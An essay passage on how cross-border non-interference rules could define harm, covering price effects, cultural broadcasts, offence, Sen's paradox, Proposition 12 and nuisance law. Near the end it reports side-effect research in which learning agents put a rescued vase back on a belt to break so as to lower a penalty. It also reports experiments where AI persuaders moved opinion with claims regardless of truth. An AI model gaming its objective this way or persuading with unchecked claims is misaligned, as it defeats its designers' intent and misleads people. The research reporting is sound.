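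Physical contact is a poor guide to what people may complain about, even though it seems easy to measure, since dust touched the trees and nothing touched the tiles. Hickeringhall's guns touched nothing that belonged to Keeble, and Holt still found a wrong. The light from a neighbour's lamp does touch my land, but hardly anyone thinks it wrongs me. The drafters would need a reason for choosing this test beyond its being easy to apply.

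*The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, a reply to Endörfer and others, offers a better argument. (Economists call market effects "pecuniary externalities.") Rights have to hold for everyone, so if a trader had a right not to face competition, his rivals would have the same right, and he would violate it by trading. This rules out a general right against competition, but not a narrower rule that whoever already practises a craft in a town may keep newcomers out, since every craftsman could claim that protection in his own town.

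The same article objects that Endörfer counts every severe loss of welfare as a harm. If the singer Taylor Swift retired, she might make millions of fans miserable, and Endörfer's definition would give the state some reason to force her to keep performing. The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, on which one person harms another by setting back an interest that the other has a right to have respected. The objection is strong, but Feinberg's definition does not help the drafters much. They would have to decide what rights the tile-maker had before they could decide whether he had suffered harm, and Ridge and Vale disagree about those rights.

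### A transfer and a loss

Economists separate the two cases without first asking who has which rights. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) defines a technological externality as one party's direct effect on another's welfare or profit, and a pecuniary externality as an effect that occurs only through prices. Ridge's dust is a technological externality, and its competition is a pecuniary one. Jacob Viner drew this distinction in 1931, and economists credit Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) with showing that pecuniary externalities do not make competitive markets inefficient. An outcome is efficient in this sense if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

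Suppose that all the tile-maker's customers live in Vale and that he still sells 20,000 tiles. Then the price cut has two effects:

Tile-maker's loss = 20,000 × (10 − 8) = 40,000 crowns

Buyers' gain = 20,000 × (10 − 8) = 40,000 crowns

Vale has as many tiles and as much money as before, but the buyers keep 40,000 crowns that would have gone to the tile-maker. The dust stops forty tonnes of fruit from growing, so nobody else gets that fruit.

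If people adjust to the new price, Vale gains overall. Suppose the tile-maker stops making the 5,000 tiles that cost him between 8 and 10 crowns each, and buyers take 4,000 more tiles, which they value at between 8 and 10 crowns each. If these costs and values are evenly spread, he loses 2 crowns on each of the 15,000 tiles he still sells and an average of 1 crown on each of the 5,000 he gives up, or 35,000 crowns in all. The buyers save 2 crowns on each of 20,000 tiles and gain an average of 1 crown on each of the extra 4,000, or 44,000 crowns in all, so Vale is 9,000 crowns better off.

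The dust can also lead Ridge to make a wasteful decision. Because Ridge doesn't pay for the 40,000 crowns' worth of lost fruit, it would fire a kiln that earned only 30,000 crowns, leaving the two communities 10,000 crowns poorer overall. The tile-maker's loss can't cause such waste, because the buyers gain as much as the tile-maker loses. The present kiln earns more than the lost fruit is worth, so closing it would make the two communities poorer overall. Efficiency is therefore a reason to tax the dust and leave the tile price alone, but not to ban the kiln.

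A transfer is still a loss to the person who pays it. If a thief stole 40,000 crowns from the tile-maker and shared them among the town's roofers, the gains would also equal the loss, but the tile-maker would still be 40,000 crowns poorer. Offsetting gains against losses also assumes that a crown matters equally whoever has it, which a poor tile-maker with rich customers might dispute. Where the customers live matters too. If they all lived in a third town, Vale would lose the whole 40,000 crowns and people outside it would gain them.

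Endörfer argues that efficiency cannot justify the exemption by itself. He uses the economist Ronald Coase's point that people can sometimes bargain their way out of an externality. If Alice would get $50 worth of pleasure from breaking Bob's legs, and Bob values his unbroken legs at $60, he might pay her $51 not to break them. This bargain is efficient, so if efficiency were enough, the state would have to leave Alice alone. A defender of markets will say that the bargain was not voluntary because Bob paid under threat. That is surely right, but it depends on Bob having a right to his legs regardless of what is efficient. The efficiency argument therefore depends on first settling who owns what, so it does not avoid the dispute about rights.

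### When the sums do not cancel

The neat result also requires conditions that real markets do not meet. Greenwald and Stiglitz studied economies in which people lack information or cannot trade in every risk, which they said means "for practical purposes, all economies". There, a government can almost always find a tax or subsidy that would make everyone better off. To test for this, they introduce a small tax *t* where there was none, compensate people so that each is exactly as well off as before, and see whether the government has any money left:

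dR/dt = Σ (∂π/∂z)(dz/dt) − Σ (∂E/∂z)(dz/dt)

- R is the government's revenue after it has paid the compensation.
- π is a firm's profit, and the first sum runs over all firms.
- E is the least a household must spend to stay as well off as before, and the second sum runs over all households.
- z stands for whatever else affects a firm or household besides prices and its own income, such as pollution or the average quality of goods.

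The direct effects of price changes cancel out of the formula, because sellers gain what buyers lose. If the result is not zero, a small tax or subsidy leaves the government with money it could share out. The result can differ from zero because markets also affect z. Suppose nobody in Vale can tell a tile that will last fifty years from one that will crack in five, and 8 crowns does not cover the cost of making the durable kind. Producers stop making durable tiles, the average tile gets worse, and buyers lose something that no seller gains. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model of such a market, any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial.

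Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) showed in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* that a lack of insurance can have a similar effect. They point out that people cannot insure their earning abilities and businesses cannot insure against loss of profits. In their first numerical example, two groups produce different goods, and conditions that favour one group are bad for the other. Without insurance, each producer works hard to have something to sell in bad conditions. If the whole group put in less effort, its goods would be scarcer and sell for more when its members were poorest, but no single producer can move the price. Everyone's expected utility is 1.2091 under competition and would be 1.2106 if everyone followed a riskier plan. In their second example, everyone would instead gain by taking less risk.

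None of this shows that Vale should protect its tile-maker. The remedies are taxes and subsidies fitted to particular markets, and Lee and Zeckhauser's two examples require opposite remedies. But a drafter who exempts price effects on the grounds that they waste nothing is relying on a claim that is false in most markets. The drafter could investigate each market separately, or keep the simple exemption and accept some waste.

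### Losing a livelihood

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Endörfer quotes, wrote that price changes can force people to leave their "homes, occupations, families, countries, and cultures", or even to starve. Imagine that Vale had no orchards and fifty families there lived by making tiles. If Ridge's prices closed every workshop, buyers elsewhere might gain more crowns than the families lost, yet Vale might be empty in ten years. People who thought of tile-making as a craft to hand down to their children would not accept crowns as the measure of their loss.

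*The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities* replies that someone put out of business can normally find other satisfying work, and that if she can't, the state has failed her rather than her competitor. This is a fair answer about income within one country. It is a weaker answer for people in Vale who wanted to keep making tiles. It also assumes a state that owes them jobs, and Ridge and Vale may not share one.

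The economist Friedrich Hayek appealed to consent instead. He wrote that people who have agreed to play the market game and profited from it have a moral obligation to accept the results when they lose. Endörfer imagines Ann, who sells apples until a cheaper fruit stall ruins her. She could have changed trades beforehand, but only at a cost. Villagers beside a polluted river could also move away at a cost, and nobody thinks they consent to the pollution by staying. Endörfer adds that someone too poor to survive a bad year may have no good reason to agree to the game. Hayek's argument may apply to a town that has grown rich by trading, but not to a community that never took part in the market.

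Such a community could refuse to let Ridge's tiles in. The rule would then exempt competition in general but let each community close its own market, so neither would have to accept the other's view of trade. This is probably the most neutral arrangement available, but it leaves two problems. First, Vale's buyers would keep paying 40,000 crowns a year more than they need to, and those who objected could say that Vale was now interfering with them. The drafters would then have to decide whether the rule protects communities or the people in them. Second, Vale can close only its own market. If its tile-makers depend on sales to a third town, Ridge can ruin them by taking those sales, and Vale could prevent this only by controlling what the third town buys.

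## Deciding whether cultural influence counts

Vale can turn Ridge's tiles back at the border, but Ridge's broadcasts would be harder to stop or complain about. Suppose people in Vale fast during the harvest, as their religion requires. Their children watch Ridge's programmes, in which nobody fasts, and some begin to find the custom absurd. Twenty years later, hardly anyone fasts. Ridge has sent no soldiers and damaged no property, and everyone who gave up the fast chose to. The older people in Vale may still feel that they have lost more to the broadcasts than to the dust.

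Cultural influence is hard for a non-interference rule to handle because it works through perception and choice. Nobody can avoid perceiving the outside world, so the rule cannot fully block the influence. The rule also protects people's freedom to decide, and the change happens through their decisions. Although the elders blame Ridge, for example, their own grandchildren chose to stop fasting.

### Indirect harm

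The elders have no case under Alexander's Strict Principle of Harm, which covers only violence and theft, but they do under his Loose Principle, which also covers indirect damage to the social fabric. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, he explains why he can't simply settle for the strict version. When he was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would eat one or two. He doesn't think the colleagues did anything wrong, but he also doesn't think "it's your free choice" solves the problem.

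Alexander finds the same difficulty on both sides of politics. People who used to tell conservatives to switch off programmes they disliked now worry about media that objectify women. If somebody proved that such media greatly increased the number of rapes, he doesn't see how a ban could be unacceptable. But then conservatives also deserve a hearing when they say that close-knit religious communities make people more trusting and less violent, and that some media weaken those communities.

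Old disputes over what to ban resume at this point. One person wants to ban gay marriage because he expects it to spread disease, and another wants to ban religious schools because she expects their pupils to commit hate crimes. Both say they are preventing harm, so keeping any freedom depends on winning an argument about its effects. Alexander expects the more powerful group to win those arguments.

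Better evidence would settle some of these arguments, but not the one about the fast, because everyone in Vale may agree that the broadcasts ended it and still disagree about whether that was a loss. Even with tobacco, where the harm is clear, someone has to decide how many cases of cancer justify removing a billboard.

### Letting each community set its own limit

Alexander's remedy is to let each community decide how much information it receives from the others. A community that rejects media objectifying women can forbid others from broadcasting such media to it, and one that wants to live without modern technology can keep televisions out. UniGov, the common government, only has to establish the fact of whether the community refused a programme, without judging whether the programme is harmful.

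This is a clever way to end the argument, but it restricts speakers outside the community. Radio signals don't stop at borders. If Ridge has to turn down its transmitter, its own border villages lose their reception, and Vale has in effect decided what people in Ridge may hear. UniGov could forbid only programmes aimed at Vale, but the programmes that spill over would weaken the fast just as much.

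Mill's rule keeps soldiers out but lets preachers in, while Alexander's lets a community turn back both. In *On Liberty*, Mill strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy but denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilized, as long as unhappy members are free to leave. He was willing to let opponents send missionaries to preach against polygamy. At home, they could resist Mormon teaching by any fair means, which in his view did not include silencing the teachers.

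The remedy also restricts people inside the community, because some members decide for the rest how much they can hear. A nineteen-year-old in Vale who wants to listen to Ridge's music can't, because her neighbours stop her. Alexander would point out that she can leave free of charge, but emigrating is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to listen to the radio. Later in the same essay, he also doubts that people make much use of such a right. Americans can easily move to another state, and many could move to Canada, but very few do so for political reasons, because their families, friends, jobs and property are where they already live.

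The hardest conflict concerns children. UniGov requires them to take a class that teaches them about the other communities, gives them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains how to ask to leave. A community that has chosen no contact with outsiders must therefore let an outsider teach its children. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who the teachers are and who decides the curriculum. One reader replied that Alexander meant the archipelago as a model to think with, not as a proposal. That is a fair defence of the essay, but anyone drafting a real rule has to answer both questions.

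A teacher could truthfully tell Vale's children that people in Ridge don't fast, but telling them that fasting is optional would be taking sides. It is hard to see how a teacher could explain the right to leave without suggesting that fasting is optional. There is a good reason for the class, since a right to leave is worth little to someone who doesn't know there is anywhere else to go. But this reason assumes that a child's chance to choose her own life matters more than her parents' chance to pass on theirs, and some communities exist largely because their members reject that assumption.

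### Threats and propaganda

Neyman's night-watchman AI would forbid the threat to draw Muhammad, but nothing in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would stop an American newspaper from printing the same drawings for its own reasons. The AI would thus take account of the distress only when someone used it as leverage. This position is coherent, and laws against blackmail are similar in that they can forbid threats to do something lawful. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because negotiators always use whatever leverage they have.

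Another commenter warned that a superintelligence controlled by the United States or China might use propaganda to disrupt the other country's culture. The commenter thought that the night watchman could prevent this, but that it would be harder to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence than to recognize an invasion. If the designers drew the line slightly wrong, the mistake might become permanent.

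Recent experiments give some idea of what the night watchman would have to classify. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked paid online participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters.

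The AI systems led because they produced more text. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false.

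The effects also faded. Among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So one conversation would not have ended Vale's fast. But Ridge broadcasts every night, and the experiment did not test the effect of years of repetition.

These results suggest that the drafters could cap how fast an AI may talk. An enforcer could apply the cap by counting words per minute, without judging any message. But the drafters would still have to decide how much persuasion is too much, and the cap would slow accurate medical advice as well as propaganda.

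### Distress at what the neighbours do

People can also suffer from knowing how others live, even if nobody tries to change their minds. For example, if Ridge's families eat behind closed doors during Vale's fast, the thought of it might torment people in Vale.

Mill gave such distress no weight. He wrote that being offended by someone's opinion is no more comparable to that person's own feeling for it than a thief's desire to take a purse is to the owner's desire to keep it. This is persuasive if opinions belong to individuals as purses do, but someone who thinks that a single act of impiety brings punishment on everybody will not grant that. Mill made an exception for public indecency, because an act that is nobody else's business in private can wrong other people when they have to see it.

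Joel Feinberg gave much more weight to this exception. He thought that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal ban, even when nobody suffers harm. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg modelled offence on nuisances such as a foul smell. He imagined a bus on which other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. You can't ignore them, and you can't reasonably get off because you are on your way to an important appointment. Feinberg thought lawmakers should weigh how bad the offence is, how many people feel it and how easily they could avoid it against the value of the conduct.

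This test usually protects what people do in private, since people in Vale need not look. But according to the abstract of Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, the nuisance model is inadequate for "profound offenses". The desecration of a grave, for example, can appal people who never see it.

The weighing also depends on local standards of decency. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024) cites *Tagami v. City of Chicago*, in which a federal appeals court referred to "promoting traditional moral norms and public order" in a case about a woman who bared her breasts in public. A court in a community with different traditions might have found no reason to forbid this.

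Simpson accepts that offence can reduce people's freedom, but he argues that regulating it probably teaches people to take offence more often. This conjecture is plausible, and it is awkward for anyone enforcing rules between communities, because if Vale gets more protection the more upset its members are, its leaders have a reason to keep them upset.

### Sen's paradox

Preferences about other people's lives cause trouble even when nobody asks for a ban. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in a short and famous paper. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, considered ways of ranking outcomes for a whole society and showed that none can always meet three conditions:

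- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever preferences people have.
- **The Pareto principle:** if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have some personal matter on which their own preference decides society's ranking.

His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does. They rank these outcomes from best to worst as follows:

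- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these odd preferences. Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would hate reading it, but he thinks it would do less damage in his hands than in Lewd's.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers that nobody does, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
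2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

Society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody", "nobody" above "Prude", and "Prude" above "Lewd", so whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher.

A non-interference rule breaks the circle by leaving each man to decide for himself. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Anyone who defends the rule by saying it gives people what they want has to explain this case.

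The natural explanation is that the rule should ignore meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about how other people live, but we can identify these only if we know whose business something is. That is easy with a novel. If we count only what each man wants for himself, Lewd wants to read the book, Prude wants not to, and there is no conflict. In Vale, the elders regard the fast as something the community does together, and the young regard it as something each person does alone, so the elders' wish that everyone fast is meddlesome only if the young are right.

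Some critics accepted Sen's proof but denied that his condition described liberalism, and Sen later replied to them. A similar paradox can arise under other conceptions of freedom. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found a version of it in the republican idea of freedom, which holds that a person is free if nobody has arbitrary power over him. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can also arise when people describe the same events differently, as Ridge and Vale would.

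### Pigs in other states

The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with moral objections that crossed a border in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Tidgren reports in *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge* that 63 per cent of California's voters approved a law about the treatment of farm animals in 2018. The law bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around or stretch their legs in, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers in other states. Two farming organizations sued.

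The challengers first argued that a state may almost never control business outside its borders, even if it treats its own producers the same. The Court rejected this argument because nearly every state law affects other states, and a ban on all such effects would threaten laws that states have long had the power to pass.

The farmers also asked the Court to weigh their costs against the law's benefits to Californians. Three justices thought no court could do this, because money and moral concern have no common measure. Pro Farmer's *Supreme Court Rules on California Proposition 12 in Blow to Hog Industry* quotes Justice Gorsuch, who wrote "Your guess is as good as ours" and said that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought that courts could weigh these costs and benefits, but that the farmers had not shown a large enough burden.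 Justice Kavanaugh, in a partial dissent quoted in Howe's *Court upholds California animal-welfare law* (2023), accused California of trying to impose its moral preferences on the rest of the nation.

Both sides could have appealed to a non-interference rule. California could have said it was only deciding what its own shops sell, and a farmer elsewhere could have said Californians were deciding the size of his pens. A buyer as large as California can change how people live across the border by closing its market, so letting each community close its own market may be a less neutral way to handle competition than it seemed.

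Mill's argument against meddling doesn't settle the case either. He imagined a Muslim majority banning pork and objected that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes. But Proposition 12 is partly about the suffering of pigs, which is a harm to others only if pigs count as others.

Gorsuch suggested leaving the choice to voters, but farmers in other states had no vote in California. They are represented in Congress, which can override state laws of this kind, whereas Ridge and Vale have no common parliament.

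### Four tests for influence

Drafters who want to permit ordinary conversation and forbid brainwashing could ask whether an influence coerces, deceives, bypasses reason, or reaches an audience that did not agree to receive it. Each test assumes a different view of autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life.

Under a ban on coercion, people count as autonomous if nobody takes away their options by force or threats. This is the narrowest of the four tests and probably the easiest to agree on. It would allow the tobacco billboard, all of Ridge's programmes and everything the AI systems did in the persuasion experiments. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options intact and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Anyone who shares his worry will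 want a broader test.

The deception test treats people as autonomous when they can act on true beliefs. The participants in the persuasion experiments were so bad at noticing false claims that there is a strong practical argument for the test. An enforcer can usually check a claim about tax rates. But if a broadcaster in Ridge says that no god ever asked for a fast, people in Vale will call it false, and people in Ridge will say the same of Vale's sermons. The enforcer could avoid ruling on religion by banning only deliberate lies, but that would still allow sincere errors and misleading selections of true facts. It would also allow a billboard that says "Smoke Marlboro", because the billboard makes no claim.

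On the third view, people are autonomous when they decide by reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and lets the other person think them over, while manipulation deliberately gets around that person's capacity to reason. It is hard to tell when this has happened. One influential definition treats manipulation as hidden influence, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging and guilt trips are manipulative and hard to miss. If any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, so does dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo instead defines manipulation as deliberately interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. This definition fits many examples better, but an enforcer would have to know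 what reasons people have, and Ridge and Vale disagree about whether anyone has a reason to fast.

The experimental evidence makes this test look even harder. The AI systems in the debating experiment won by supplying more claims, which seems closer to giving people too much reasoning than to bypassing it. Getting people to act may work differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Supplying information about the issue, one of the best strategies for changing opinions, was the least effective of eight for getting signatures, although it still worked.

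An enforcer could not simply count manipulative tricks either. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI used such tricks did not reliably predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Results also varied between countries, so a limit that suited Ridge might not suit Vale.

Consent to receive assumes that people should control what reaches their minds. The enforcer doesn't have to judge the message, but people can't know how an idea will affect them before they hear it. Warning them may not help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), telling participants that an AI would promote some products, and labelling those products as sponsored, reduced the AI's persuasion rate only slightly, to 55.5 per cent.

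The drafters must also decide whose consent counts. Alexander's rule requires the community's consent, which assumes that the community is what should be autonomous. If each adult decided individually, the nineteen-year-old could listen and her grandparents could switch off. Her grandparents could object that they wanted to live among people who keep the fast and never minded hearing the programmes themselves, so switching off their own radio wouldn't give them what they wanted.

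## Choosing the baseline for harm

Dust raises none of these questions about autonomy, and almost everyone would let the rule cover it. Ridge and Vale can still accept every figure about the harvest and disagree about whether the dust did any harm. People normally call an outcome harmful by comparing it with some other state of affairs, the baseline, and there are several to choose from. Vale picked 1,010 tonnes of fruit this year:

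| Baseline | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The past state | Last year's 1,000 tonnes | Vale gained 10 tonnes |
| What would have happened otherwise | 1,050 tonnes without the kiln | Vale lost 40 tonnes |
| An entitlement | 1,010 tonnes, if Ridge has a prior right to emit the dust | Vale lost nothing it was owed |
| A non-comparative standard of bad states | None | No harm unless people in Vale are hungry or ill |

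The past is the easiest baseline to check, because Vale weighed last year's fruit. But a rule that uses it also holds Ridge responsible for everything else that has changed since. This year good weather hid the damage. In a drought, the orchards might have yielded 800 tonnes without the dust and 770 with it. Under a comparison with last year, Ridge would then be blamed for 230 lost tonnes when its dust had destroyed 30.

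The second baseline, how the person would have fared without the act, avoids this mistake. On the most widely accepted account, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) in *Counterfactual harm*, an act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it. An entitlement baseline, as in Feinberg's definition of harm, instead compares what people have with what they have a right to.

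Some philosophers define harm without comparing the outcome to a baseline. In a passage Richens and colleagues quote, Elizabeth Harman wrote that we harm someone by causing "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death". By this definition, dust that makes a child cough would harm her regardless of how she felt last year, but forty missing tonnes of fruit would harm nobody as long as Vale had enough to eat. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's prize surely harms the winner, even if the winner is still rich. The definition also depends on who writes the list. Ridge and Vale would both include disease, but Vale's elders might add the end of the fast.

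Matthew Hanser defines harm in terms of events rather than states. On his account, losing some of a basic good is a first-level harm, gaining some is a first-level benefit, and being prevented from getting a first-level benefit is a second-level harm. Vale would therefore have gained ten tonnes and suffered a second-level harm of forty. The account describes the year quite well, but Richens and colleagues point out that it does not attribute a harm to a cause, so an enforcer could not use it to tell whether the dust or a frost caused Vale's harm.

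*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved ideas. Drafters who took his advice would still need a way to specify which cross-boundary effects to forbid.

### A second kiln

The counterfactual baseline gives an odd result when someone else would have done the same damage. Suppose a third town had planned an identical kiln on the next hill and dropped the plan only because Ridge built first. Without Ridge's kiln, the third town's dust would have fallen on the same trees, and Vale would still have picked 1,010 tonnes. Vale's counterfactual loss is then zero instead of 40 tonnes, even though Ridge's dust is on the trees and the third town never built its kiln.

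The counterfactual account of harm faces a problem that philosophers call preemption. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues solve this with a definition of causation that holds some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that no cannonball killed Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, if we hold fixed that the third town built no kiln and remove Ridge's, the harvest rises to 1,050 tonnes. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by measuring only the harm that occurs through chosen causal paths. Here they would exclude the path by which Ridge's decision stopped the third town from building.

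But someone has to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob only in the first story. To get both verdicts, Richens and colleagues leave out the path through Eve in the first story and include it in the second. In their view, these are different kinds of harm, and anyone asking whether Alice harmed Bob has to say which kind they mean.

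Ridge could take advantage of this. Suppose the third town's kiln would have been dirtier and Vale would have lost 80 tonnes to it. Ridge's kiln then directly caused Vale to lose 40 tonnes, but left it 40 tonnes better off than it would otherwise have been. Ridge will say that it spared Vale something worse, and Vale will say that Ridge deserves no credit for doing less harm than another town would have done. Evidence about why Ridge built the kiln might help settle the dispute, but further study of the dust would not.

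Holding facts fixed can also lead to a finding of harm where there seems to be none. Richens and colleagues imagine a drowning soldier and an officer on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer swims out, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine that the officer had attempted a rescue, the soldier survives. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying put, even though the soldier would have died either way.

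### Who was there first

Ridge might claim a right to emit dust. If it has that right, Vale has lost nothing that belonged to Vale. One common argument for such a right is that the dust came first.

English judges heard this argument in *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879). A London confectioner had pounded his ingredients in two large mortars for more than twenty years. A doctor then built a consulting room in his own garden, against the confectioner's kitchen wall, found the noise intolerable for his work, and sued. The confectioner replied that twenty years of uninterrupted use had given him a right to make the noise.

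The Court of Appeal accepted that long use can create a right, but only where the neighbour has consented to it, and it held that a neighbour does not consent to what he has no power to stop. Nobody can physically block a noise, and before the consulting room was built, this noise did too little harm for a court to forbid it. The confectioner's twenty years therefore did not begin until the room was built, and he lost. The start date decided the case, because counting from the first use of the mortars would have favoured the confectioner, who was there first, over the neighbour who built later.

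The judges also had the future of the neighbourhood in mind. If long use alone created a right, a blacksmith who set up on an empty moor could restrict what anyone ever built nearby, and they thought this would be bad for housing. But they denied that a newcomer could build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey and close them down, because what counts as a nuisance depends on the district. These are sensible opinions about how a city should grow, and a community that valued its workshops above new houses could reject them. (Coase later used the case in his argument about bargaining.)

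Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, thought the judgment unjust. He held that people come to own unowned resources by using them first, as a settler does by clearing and farming land, and he applied this "homesteading" principle to noise and smoke. In his view, an airport that opens among empty fields and makes a certain level of noise over them has homesteaded the right to continue at that level. People who later buy houses there can sue if the noise gets louder, but not over the original level. An airport that opens beside existing houses is liable for all of its noise. Rothbard treated factory smoke in the same way, and said that under a just law later arrivals would have no claim because they knew what they were getting into.

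As the story stands, Vale wins under Rothbard's rule because the orchards were there before the kiln. But suppose old records show that Ridge burned lime on the same hill a hundred years ago, when the slopes below were bare, and stopped when the lime ran out. Suppose also that an older map shows apple trees on those slopes a hundred and fifty years ago, before a war emptied the valley. Historians could establish who was there on each date, but not which date should count, and the choice changes the result. Vale wins if the baseline is set fifty years ago, Ridge if it is set a hundred years ago, and Vale again if it is set a hundred and fifty years ago.

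Rothbard's rule also depends on a view about what counts as using land. In *Sturges*, somebody owned the doctor's side of the wall and kept it as a garden. Rothbard still thought the confectioner had earned the right to shake it, because the easement goes to whoever is active before the neighbouring land is developed. If Vale had kept a meadow empty as a place for prayer, Ridge could have homesteaded the air above it. People who think that leaving land alone is one of the best uses of it would not accept this.

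Each rule also encourages a different kind of bad behaviour. A town gains under Rothbard's rule by making smoke before it needs to, while the English court's rule lets a newcomer build beside a solitary forge and have it silenced. The Supreme Court of Arizona tried to avoid both results in 1972, when a retirement town had expanded towards a cattle feedlot and its residents were suffering from the smell and flies. The court ordered the feedlot to stop operating there, but made the developer pay for the move because he had brought the residents to it.

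### When AI researchers had to write it down

A judge can choose the baseline after hearing the case, but AI researchers needed one in advance when they tried to stop learning systems from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. These systems learned by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Nobody could list every object the systems should leave alone, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a system changed the world at all.

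Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that such a penalty combines two separate choices:

Total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

- r is the reward for the task.
- s is the state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state.
- d measures how far s deviates from s′.
- β sets how much the deviation matters.

They then tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. The first was the starting state, which is like comparing Vale's harvest with last year's. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But nobody could restore the starting state once the customer had eaten it, so the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three measures of deviation. An enforcer with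 this baseline would have a reason to stop Vale's own farmers from replacing their old apple trees.

The second baseline, called inaction, was the state the world would have been in if the agent had never acted. It gave the agent no reason to interfere with the customer's dinner, but it created a problem in another gridworld, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an AI enforcer that had cured a blight in Vale's orchards could reduce its penalty by letting the trees die.

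Krakovna and colleagues adapted the third baseline, stepwise inaction, from an idea in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). At each step, the agent compares its latest action with doing nothing at that step. Because some effects are delayed, it also has to predict what would follow from each choice. For example, putting a vase on the belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. With this baseline, the agent neither took the sushi nor put the vase back.

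Stepwise inaction would still make a poor rule for Ridge and Vale, because each day's baseline includes all the damage done up to that day. An agent that poisoned the soil yesterday was penalized yesterday. Today it compares its options with doing nothing to a field that is already poisoned, so it has no reason to clean the field. Undoing one's own effects was a fault in the vase experiment, but it is usually desirable when the effect is pollution.

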